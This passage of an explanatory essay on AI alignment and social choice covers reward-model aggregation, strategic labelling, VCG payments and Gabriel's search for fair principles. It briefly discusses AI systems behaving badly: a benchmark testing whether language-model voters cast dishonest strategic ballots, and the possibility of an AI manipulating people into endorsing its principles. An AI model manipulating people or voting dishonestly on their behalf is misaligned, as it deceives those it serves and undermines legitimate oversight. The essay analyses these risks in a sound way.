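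This happens because choice probabilities level off as people care more. The minority's utility gap is 25 times the majority's, but its choice probabilities are only about 10 times as far from 50 percent. The same is true of Ana. At β = 5 she picks X 99 percent of the time, while Ben and Cal pick Y 88 and 92 percent of the time. People therefore choose X in only about 40 percent of comparisons, and the reward model scores Y higher even though X has the higher total. The loss here is small, since Y's total is 90 percent of X's. The bound describes the worst case, and most populations will lose less.

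Standard RLHF can do worse than the bound. With the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, its distortion can grow exponentially with β. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to do at least as well as any rival in head-to-head comparisons, matches the bound exactly.

Halpern and colleagues describe structural assumptions under which two comparisons per person can be enough. If people were asked the same question twice and answered afresh each time, a quarter of the indifferent population would pick X both times, compared with half of the divided one. In practice people may repeat their first choice, so the second question usually has to be different, and researchers need assumptions about how a person's utilities for different answers are related. The method also has to keep track of who made which choices. Gölz and colleagues show that their bound applies to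 RLHF and Nash learning however many comparisons each person makes, because both use only the pooled results.

These calculations give everyone the same β, which already assumes a common unit. Suppose Ben picks Y 98 percent of the time. He might have a utility gap of 0.8 and a β of 5, or a gap of 0.4 and a β of 10. Observing more of his choices can't distinguish these cases, because only the product of the two numbers affects what he does. A shared β resolves the ambiguity by treating consistency as a measure of how much people care, so careful annotators seem to care more than careless ones.

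Ng defends a similar assumption in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, which compares people by the smallest increase in happiness that each can notice. The idea goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth. A shared β is a fixed link of the kind List describes. It may be sensible, but designers assume it rather than infer it from the data.

### Reasons to lie

All of this assumes that people answer honestly. If Ben says Y is worth 1 to him when it is really worth 0.4, Y wins by 1.5 to 1.0, and any report above 0.5 would also have made Y win. Ben gains 0.4 from the lie, and Ana loses 1. She can't exaggerate in return, because she is already at the top of the scale. If everyone exaggerates as much as the scale allows, Ana reports 1 for X, Ben and Cal report 1 for Y, and adding the reports gives the same result as a majority vote.

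With two options, a majority vote is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their preference, since voting for X never helps Y. With three or more, a supporter of a hopeless candidate may do better by voting for their second choice. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this problem affects every voting rule, other than a dictatorship, that picks a single winner without using chance and under which at least three options could win. Under any such rule, there is some situation in which somebody gains by voting dishonestly.

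*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to AI training. In one example, two labellers each care about a different quality of an answer, say brevity and warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, and answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. With honest labels, A wins with a total of 1.0 to B's 0.75. If the labeller who likes brevity pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, A's reported total falls to 0.5 and B wins. This raises the liar's utility from 0.5 to 0.75 but lowers the true total from 1.0 to 0.75.

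Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under one existing method, a single strategic labeller among k can bring welfare down almost to zero by exaggerating about a feature that nobody really cares about. But requiring the method to be strategyproof can also reduce welfare. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method must in effect follow one labeller or choose between two fixed options, so in the worst case it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, or 1 percent with a hundred labellers.

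They get better results by restricting the problem and using medians. Suppose three labellers put weights of 1, 3 and 4 on brevity. If the third reports 100 instead of 4, the average jumps from 2.7 to 35, but the median stays at 3. The method estimates each labeller's weights, takes the median for each feature, and allows for errors in the estimates. It requires rewards that are linear in known features, enough freedom to adjust each feature independently, and comparisons that cover the possible behaviours well. Under these conditions, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks as each labeller makes more comparisons. If the number of labellers also grows, the result approaches the best possible average.

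That last guarantee relies on the median being close to the average, which it isn't in the running example. The gain from choosing Y instead of X is −1 for Ana, 0.4 for Ben and 0.5 for Cal. The average is slightly negative, which favours X, but the median is 0.4, which favours Y. Using the median stops Ben from exaggerating, but it also leaves out how much Ana really has at stake.

### Paying for honest reports

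Economists can keep the intensities and remove the reason to lie by charging people for their influence. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, each person pays the amount that everyone else loses because of their participation, judged by the others' reports. Without Ben, X would win and give Ana and Cal a total of 1.0. If Ben reports 1, Y wins and they get 0.5. Ben would then pay 0.5 to gain 0.4, so the lie would leave him worse off. If Y were really worth 0.6 to him, he would win by telling the truth and still come out ahead after paying 0.5. With honest reports X wins, and Ana pays 0.9, which is what Ben and Cal lose because of her.

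But two liars can defeat the scheme. If Ben and Cal both report 1, Y wins by 2 to 1. Without Ben, the best total for the others would be 1. With him, their reported total is still 1, because Cal claims to get 1 from Y. Ben therefore pays nothing, and by the same calculation neither does Cal.

A deeper difficulty is that people pay in money, so the mechanism works as intended only if money is worth the same to everyone. Suppose that Ana and Cal would each pay £100 for 0.1 units of utility, but Ben is poor and would pay only £20. If X is worth 1.0 to Ana, and Y is worth 0.6 to Ben and 0.5 to Cal, then Y produces more total welfare, 1.1 to 1.0. But Ana offers £1,000 for X, while Ben and Cal offer £120 and £500 for Y. X wins, £1,000 to £620, because Ben has less money to offer. Using money as the common unit makes the comparison easy, but it counts poor people's welfare for less.

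The assumption is more reasonable for small commercial decisions. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, combine such payments with pairwise comparisons and test the method on a simulated electricity market. A grid operator needs households to shift their heating or laundry and asks each one which of two schedules it prefers. The operator uses the answers to estimate what each change costs the household and to calculate the payments. The most a household can gain by lying falls roughly with the square root of the number of questions. Landolt and colleagues assume they know each household's β and set it to 1 for everyone.

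### Machines that vote

People often don't notice when a false vote would get them a better outcome, but an AI system that votes on their behalf might. In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) designed a test of this with 600 small elections under five voting rules. The test gives a language model its preferences and the other four ballots. The model then casts its own vote, and a program that has tried every possible ballot checks whether a better one existed. In half of the elections, a false vote gets a better outcome than an honest one.

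Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues have published the test without results for any language model, so it doesn't yet show whether models find these votes. They report that a random ballot improves the outcome in 22 percent of the elections where improvement is possible, but in only 13 percent under the Borda rule. They also cite earlier experiments with more than 100,000 small neural networks, which found Borda comparatively easy for a trained network to manipulate. This is a reason for concern about RLHF, which is similar to Borda.

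### Asking how much people care

An AI can make exaggeration pointless by recording only which side each person takes. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study rules of this kind for AI systems that make many choices between two options. One is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and does what they want. In the example, it chooses X a third of the time, for an expected total of 0.93. Nobody can gain by lying, but the worst-case loss has no limit, because a small minority may care enormously about something that everyone else slightly opposes.

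Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't find that pattern in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers. The rule lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare in those cases. The amount of welfare lost by ignoring intensity therefore depends on how many people are in Ana's position, with far more at stake than those who outvote them. To find out, designers have to ask people how much they care, and anyone who expects their answer to affect the outcome has a reason to exaggerate.

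## Gabriel's alternative: principles people can accept as fair

An AI would have less need to measure how much everyone cares if people could agree beforehand on the principles it should follow. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, proposes looking for such principles. Gabriel starts from what Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism: thoughtful people disagree about what is valuable, and evidence and argument won't bring them all to the same view. Even someone who discovered the true moral theory would have no reliable way to convince everyone else. Building that theory into a powerful AI would impose it on people who reject it, and could lead to domination.

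This applies to utilitarianism too. The rule that tells Russell's machine to add up everyone's preferences is a moral view, which Ben and Cal may not share, even though the machine has no values of its own to impose. Gabriel therefore asks designers to look for principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair, rather than for the true ones. He assumes that people are free and equal, so his approach still imposes something on those who deny this, as some moral and religious traditions do, though much less than a complete moral theory would.

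### Three ways to find fair principles

One way to find principles that people can accept as fair is to look for ones they already share. Rawls called it an overlapping consensus when people accept the same principles for different moral or religious reasons. Gabriel's main candidate is human rights. Some people support a right to protection from violence because they think human life is sacred, others because they see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state, and others because rights have worked well in practice. Each society could instead align AI with its own principles of justice. But some of those principles are oppressive, decent societies with different principles still come into conflict, and advanced AI may be as hard to divide along borders as the internet.

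Human rights are an incomplete guide for AI. Rights against being harmed have wide support, but they often don't determine what an AI should aim for, since two competing policies might both respect them. Rights to food or health care would give more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly concern what states owe individuals, so someone has to work out what they require of an AI.

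AI ethics documents might contain a more specific consensus. In 2019 Jobin, Ienca and Vayena surveyed 84 of them and found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. Gabriel concludes that it may be premature to call this an overlapping consensus on AI. Some people who agree that AI should be fair may mean only that it shouldn't be biased, while others may also mean that its benefits should be widely shared. Private industry wrote the largest share of the documents, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

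Vague principles also cause trouble in training. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that the stated principles conflict or don't favour either answer in a substantial share of the comparisons used to train models. Someone then has to interpret the principles, and people who agreed on the wording may disagree about the interpretation.

Another way is to ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, where they don't know who they will be or what they will believe. Gabriel expects that they would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thinks they would want opportunities for human control and would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. A strong version would require AI to do the most for the worst-off. If this were applied globally, an AI would have to benefit the world's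 worst-off people before it counted as aligned.

Gabriel also considers social choice, the study of how to combine many people's views into one decision. He criticises the "aggregationist" version, in which an AI continuously collects people's preferences and combines them into decisions. He argues that preferences are often inconsistent and a poor guide to what people really want, and that maximising preference satisfaction ignores how benefits are distributed. He also cites Arrow's theorem, although it applies only if the AI can't compare people's utilities. He accepts that adding principles of equity, or counting only informed preferences, would answer some of these objections.

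But Gabriel keeps a democratic version, in which people discuss and vote on the principles. An AI might work out minor rules on its own, while its fundamental goals would need the public's endorsement. Voting still aggregates people's views, but they vote on the rules the AI will follow instead of having the AI add up their preferences for each decision. Voting on the rules can make them legitimate.

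Voting on principles can turn into voting on policies. If Ana, Ben and Cal know that the AI will only ever choose between X and Y, Ana will vote for the sum, and Ben and Cal will vote for any principle that picks Y, so the result is again two to one. Voting on principles differs more from voting on policies when the principles will govern thousands of decisions and nobody can tell which decisions will go against them. People then know less about which principle would serve their own interests, which puts them closer to a veil of ignorance.

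### Does the sum ignore distribution and rights?

The complaint about distribution is correct for the plain sum, since the AI picks X even though Ben and Cal get nothing from it. Leximin ranks outcomes by how well the worst-off person does and breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off. Under this rule the AI picks Y, because the worst-off person gets 0 under either policy but the next worst-off gets 0.4 under Y and 0 under X.

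An AI can also choose Y by adding up the square roots of people's utilities, so that a gain counts for less the better off someone already is. X then scores 1, and Y scores √0.4 + √0.5 = 1.34. The objection about distribution therefore applies to the plain sum but not to every kind of aggregation.

As Harsanyi's theorem implies, an AI that averages square-root scores over a gamble can choose an option that everyone likes less than the alternative. It would give all three people 0.3 for certain rather than a 40 percent chance that everyone gets 1 and a 60 percent chance that everyone gets 0. The certain option scores 1.64 and the gamble scores 1.2, but the gamble is worth 0.4 to each person. With square-root scores, the choice between X and Y also depends on where zero is on the utility scale. If everyone's utilities are higher by 1, X wins again, by 3.414 to 3.408.

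Rights are harder to fit into a sum. Gabriel describes them as individuals' claims against the collective that resist aggregation. His example is scapegoating an innocent person to prevent violence, which is wrong even if it serves society's interest. Suppose Ana is the scapegoat and falls from 1 to 0, while each of her neighbours rises from 0.25 to 0.36. On the square-root scale, Ana loses 1 and each neighbour gains 0.1, so the gains of eleven neighbours outweigh her loss.

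Leximin protects Ana in that case because she would become the worst-off. But if she fell only to 0.3, leximin would require sacrificing her to raise a single neighbour from 0.25 to 0.36. A rule that helps the worst-off can therefore fail to protect rights. Rawls had separate principles for the two, and *Cultural theory and political philosophy* explains that his principle of equal basic liberties takes priority over his principle about the least advantaged.

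A designer could subtract a large penalty from total welfare for every rights violation, but the AI would then frame one innocent person to stop someone else from framing two. It would be better to forbid violations outright and let the AI maximise total welfare among the remaining options. Gabriel thinks such constraints may be the most promising approach, but designers must specify them fully in advance, and trained systems tend to respect them only approximately. If the constraints can be made to work, an AI can respect rights and still aggregate welfare. But total welfare would no longer be the only basis for its choices, and designers would need some other way to decide which rights to protect.

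They would need a similar principle to decide which preferences to count. Gabriel points out that people have preferences about how others live. If Ana's private life is worth 1 to her and 101 neighbours each dislike it by 0.01, an AI that counts all of these preferences will interfere with her.

### What people choose behind the veil

Harsanyi used the veil of ignorance to defend maximising the sum of welfare before Rawls used it to argue against doing so. In Harsanyi's version, someone with an equal chance of being Ana, Ben or Cal expects 0.33 from X and 0.30 from Y, so they should choose X. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would instead avoid risk by choosing the option that is best for the worst-off person, which is Y.

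Harsanyi's utilities already reflect how people feel about risk, so ordinary caution isn't enough to justify Rawls's answer. Someone behind the veil would choose Y only if they didn't assign equal odds to being each person, or if they rejected the expected-utility axioms.

Buchak's *Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* keeps Harsanyi's framework but uses a decision theory that lets people give extra weight to worse outcomes. Everyone's welfare then counts, but that of the relatively worse off counts for more. In the example, Y ranks above X once the middle position has more than 1.25 times the weight of the best one. As *Avoiding Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* explains, this turns a principle for one person's choices into a principle for society, a step that Rawls criticised. Someone who takes a risk in their own life may win or lose, but if the AI picks X, Ana gains while Ben and Cal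 lose.

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested what people choose in five online studies with 2,508 UK residents. Participants earned money by harvesting trees in a group with an AI assistant. The other three members were bots, though participants usually believed they were human. Some members had fields with more trees than others. Each participant chose whether the AI should help those with the worst fields or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best. Some participants learned which field they had before choosing, and the rest learned only afterwards.

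| Study | What was different | Participants | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 239 | 9.3 |
| 2 | Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Real-time game | 891 | 2.2 |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 |
| 5 | Principles called only "A" and "B" | 235 | No significant effect |

An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were twice as high behind the veil. Participants who made that choice behind the veil also tended to stick with it. After the task, Weidinger and colleagues asked participants to choose again for a new field. In study 2, among those who had chosen to help the worst-off and would now lose money by it, 66 percent of the veil group made the same choice again, compared with 30 percent of the others. Among those who had chosen to collect the most trees and would now lose money by it, 29 percent of the veil group and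 33 percent of the others repeated their choice.

Weidinger and colleagues think fairness explains the choices better than caution does. In study 1, mentioning fairness when explaining the choice accounted for 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 percent. But people gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons. The veil also had an effect in study 4, where participants knew that no other people would benefit, which is odd if fairness explains the choices.

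These studies don't settle the dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls. Harsanyi wanted to maximise utility rather than the number of trees, and helping the worst-off may also produce the most utility if extra trees matter more to people who have few. Participants could also choose between only two principles, while some earlier experiments found support for a mixture of the two, with a guaranteed minimum for everyone and maximisation above it.

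Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, seem to have found the opposite. Suttie (2019), in *How to trick your mind into making fair decisions*, describes two of their seven experiments. In one, participants decided whether to take a patient off oxygen to save nine earthquake victims. Those who first imagined they could be any of the ten people chose to take the patient off oxygen significantly more often. In the other, a real $200 donation could cure two people of blindness in India or one in the United States. American participants who had gone through the veil-of-ignorance exercise chose India more often.

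Huang and colleagues ruled out that thinking about probabilities alone produced the effect. In an experiment with 735 participants, a self-driving car could save nine pedestrians by killing its passenger. Some participants imagined a 9 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian, which matches the actual numbers. Others imagined a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger, and they were less likely to favour saving the pedestrians.

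The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Leximin also implies taking the patient off oxygen, because someone dies either way, but the second-worst-off person survives only if the nine are saved. For the same reason, it implies curing two people of blindness instead of one. These dilemmas therefore can't show whether people prefer maximizing the sum or leximin. The oxygen dilemma does show that the veil can make people more willing to sacrifice one person for others, which is a problem for anyone who expects the veil to produce strong individual rights.

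### Do fair principles escape the earlier objections?

The choice of principles also depends on who has standing, because people behind the veil would probably choose differently if they might turn out to be hens. Gabriel notes that principles can cover animals and people not yet born. Including them can matter even more under leximin than when welfare is summed, because a single hen's welfare could determine the AI's choice if that hen were the worst off.

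Leximin's choice also depends on how well off people are to begin with. Suppose Ana has a chronic illness that lowers her utility by 0.5 under both policies. X still has the higher sum, 0.5 to 0.4, but leximin now selects X too, because Y would leave Ana at −0.5. If Ana were healthy, she would therefore have a reason to lie, since falsely claiming an illness that lowered her utility by even 0.1 would be enough to get X.

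Rawls compared people's shares of primary goods, such as income and basic liberties, instead of their welfare. These shares are easier to check than welfare and harder to lie about. But comparing them can leave out differences that matter, since Ana could have the same income as Ben and still be worse off because she is ill.

Whoever runs the procedure can influence the result. Weidinger and colleagues chose the two principles and the words that described them. When they removed those words in study 5 but kept the charts of the outcomes, the veil had no significant effect. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), they say it is an open question how to run a fair and inclusive process.

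An AI could also manipulate people into endorsing a principle. Asking people to choose again after their circumstances change can expose a selfish choice, but not a belief that an AI has planted.

Fixed principles have one advantage: if an AI follows a fixed rule, such as one about income, it gains nothing from changing anyone's mind about the rule. But fixing principles permanently would be dangerous. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, because past societies accepted serious injustices and ours may too. If people can revise the principles, however, an AI could benefit from influencing the revisions.

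### Claims, negotiated norms and company practice

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle*, criticise two common aims for AI: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that neither gives enough guidance when a system affects several parties, since helping one may mean disappointing another, and that both neglect the need to justify the AI's behaviour to everyone it affects, not only its user. Gabriel and Keeling would instead align AI with principles that come from a fair process for handling people's claims. They think this process can produce a complete set of principles that takes account of context. That is an ambitious goal, because existing principles often conflict.

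*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's 2020 paper, argues that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and that AI decisions should include some randomness. If the utilities in the example measured the strength of each claim, a proportional lottery would pick X 53 percent of the time and Y 47 percent. Ben and Cal would have a real chance of getting what they want, but designers would again need a common scale, this time for the strength of claims.

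Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether a single AI should serve everyone. They propose many systems instead, each following norms that its stakeholders have negotiated and that suit its role. A tutoring system and a medical system could then follow different norms, and people wouldn't have to agree on a ranking of all possible outcomes.

Negotiations can fail, but a failure does less damage when there are many systems. If people can't agree on norms for a news assistant, different groups could use different assistants, and everyone could still share a medical one. This doesn't help when one decision binds everybody, as with X and Y. Negotiation also favours whoever has less to lose if it fails. If X is already in force, for example, Ana has little reason to compromise.

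AI companies have adopted parts of this approach. Anthropic's 2026 constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how each company wants its models to behave, and OpenAI sought public input on its document in 2025. The public can examine and dispute written principles more easily than the scores of a reward model. But when a company consults the public and then decides what to adopt, people don't get the vote that Gabriel's democratic version calls for.

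In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written list of principles. They argue that where people reasonably disagree, none of the three gives a model's morally controversial answers enough justification or political legitimacy.
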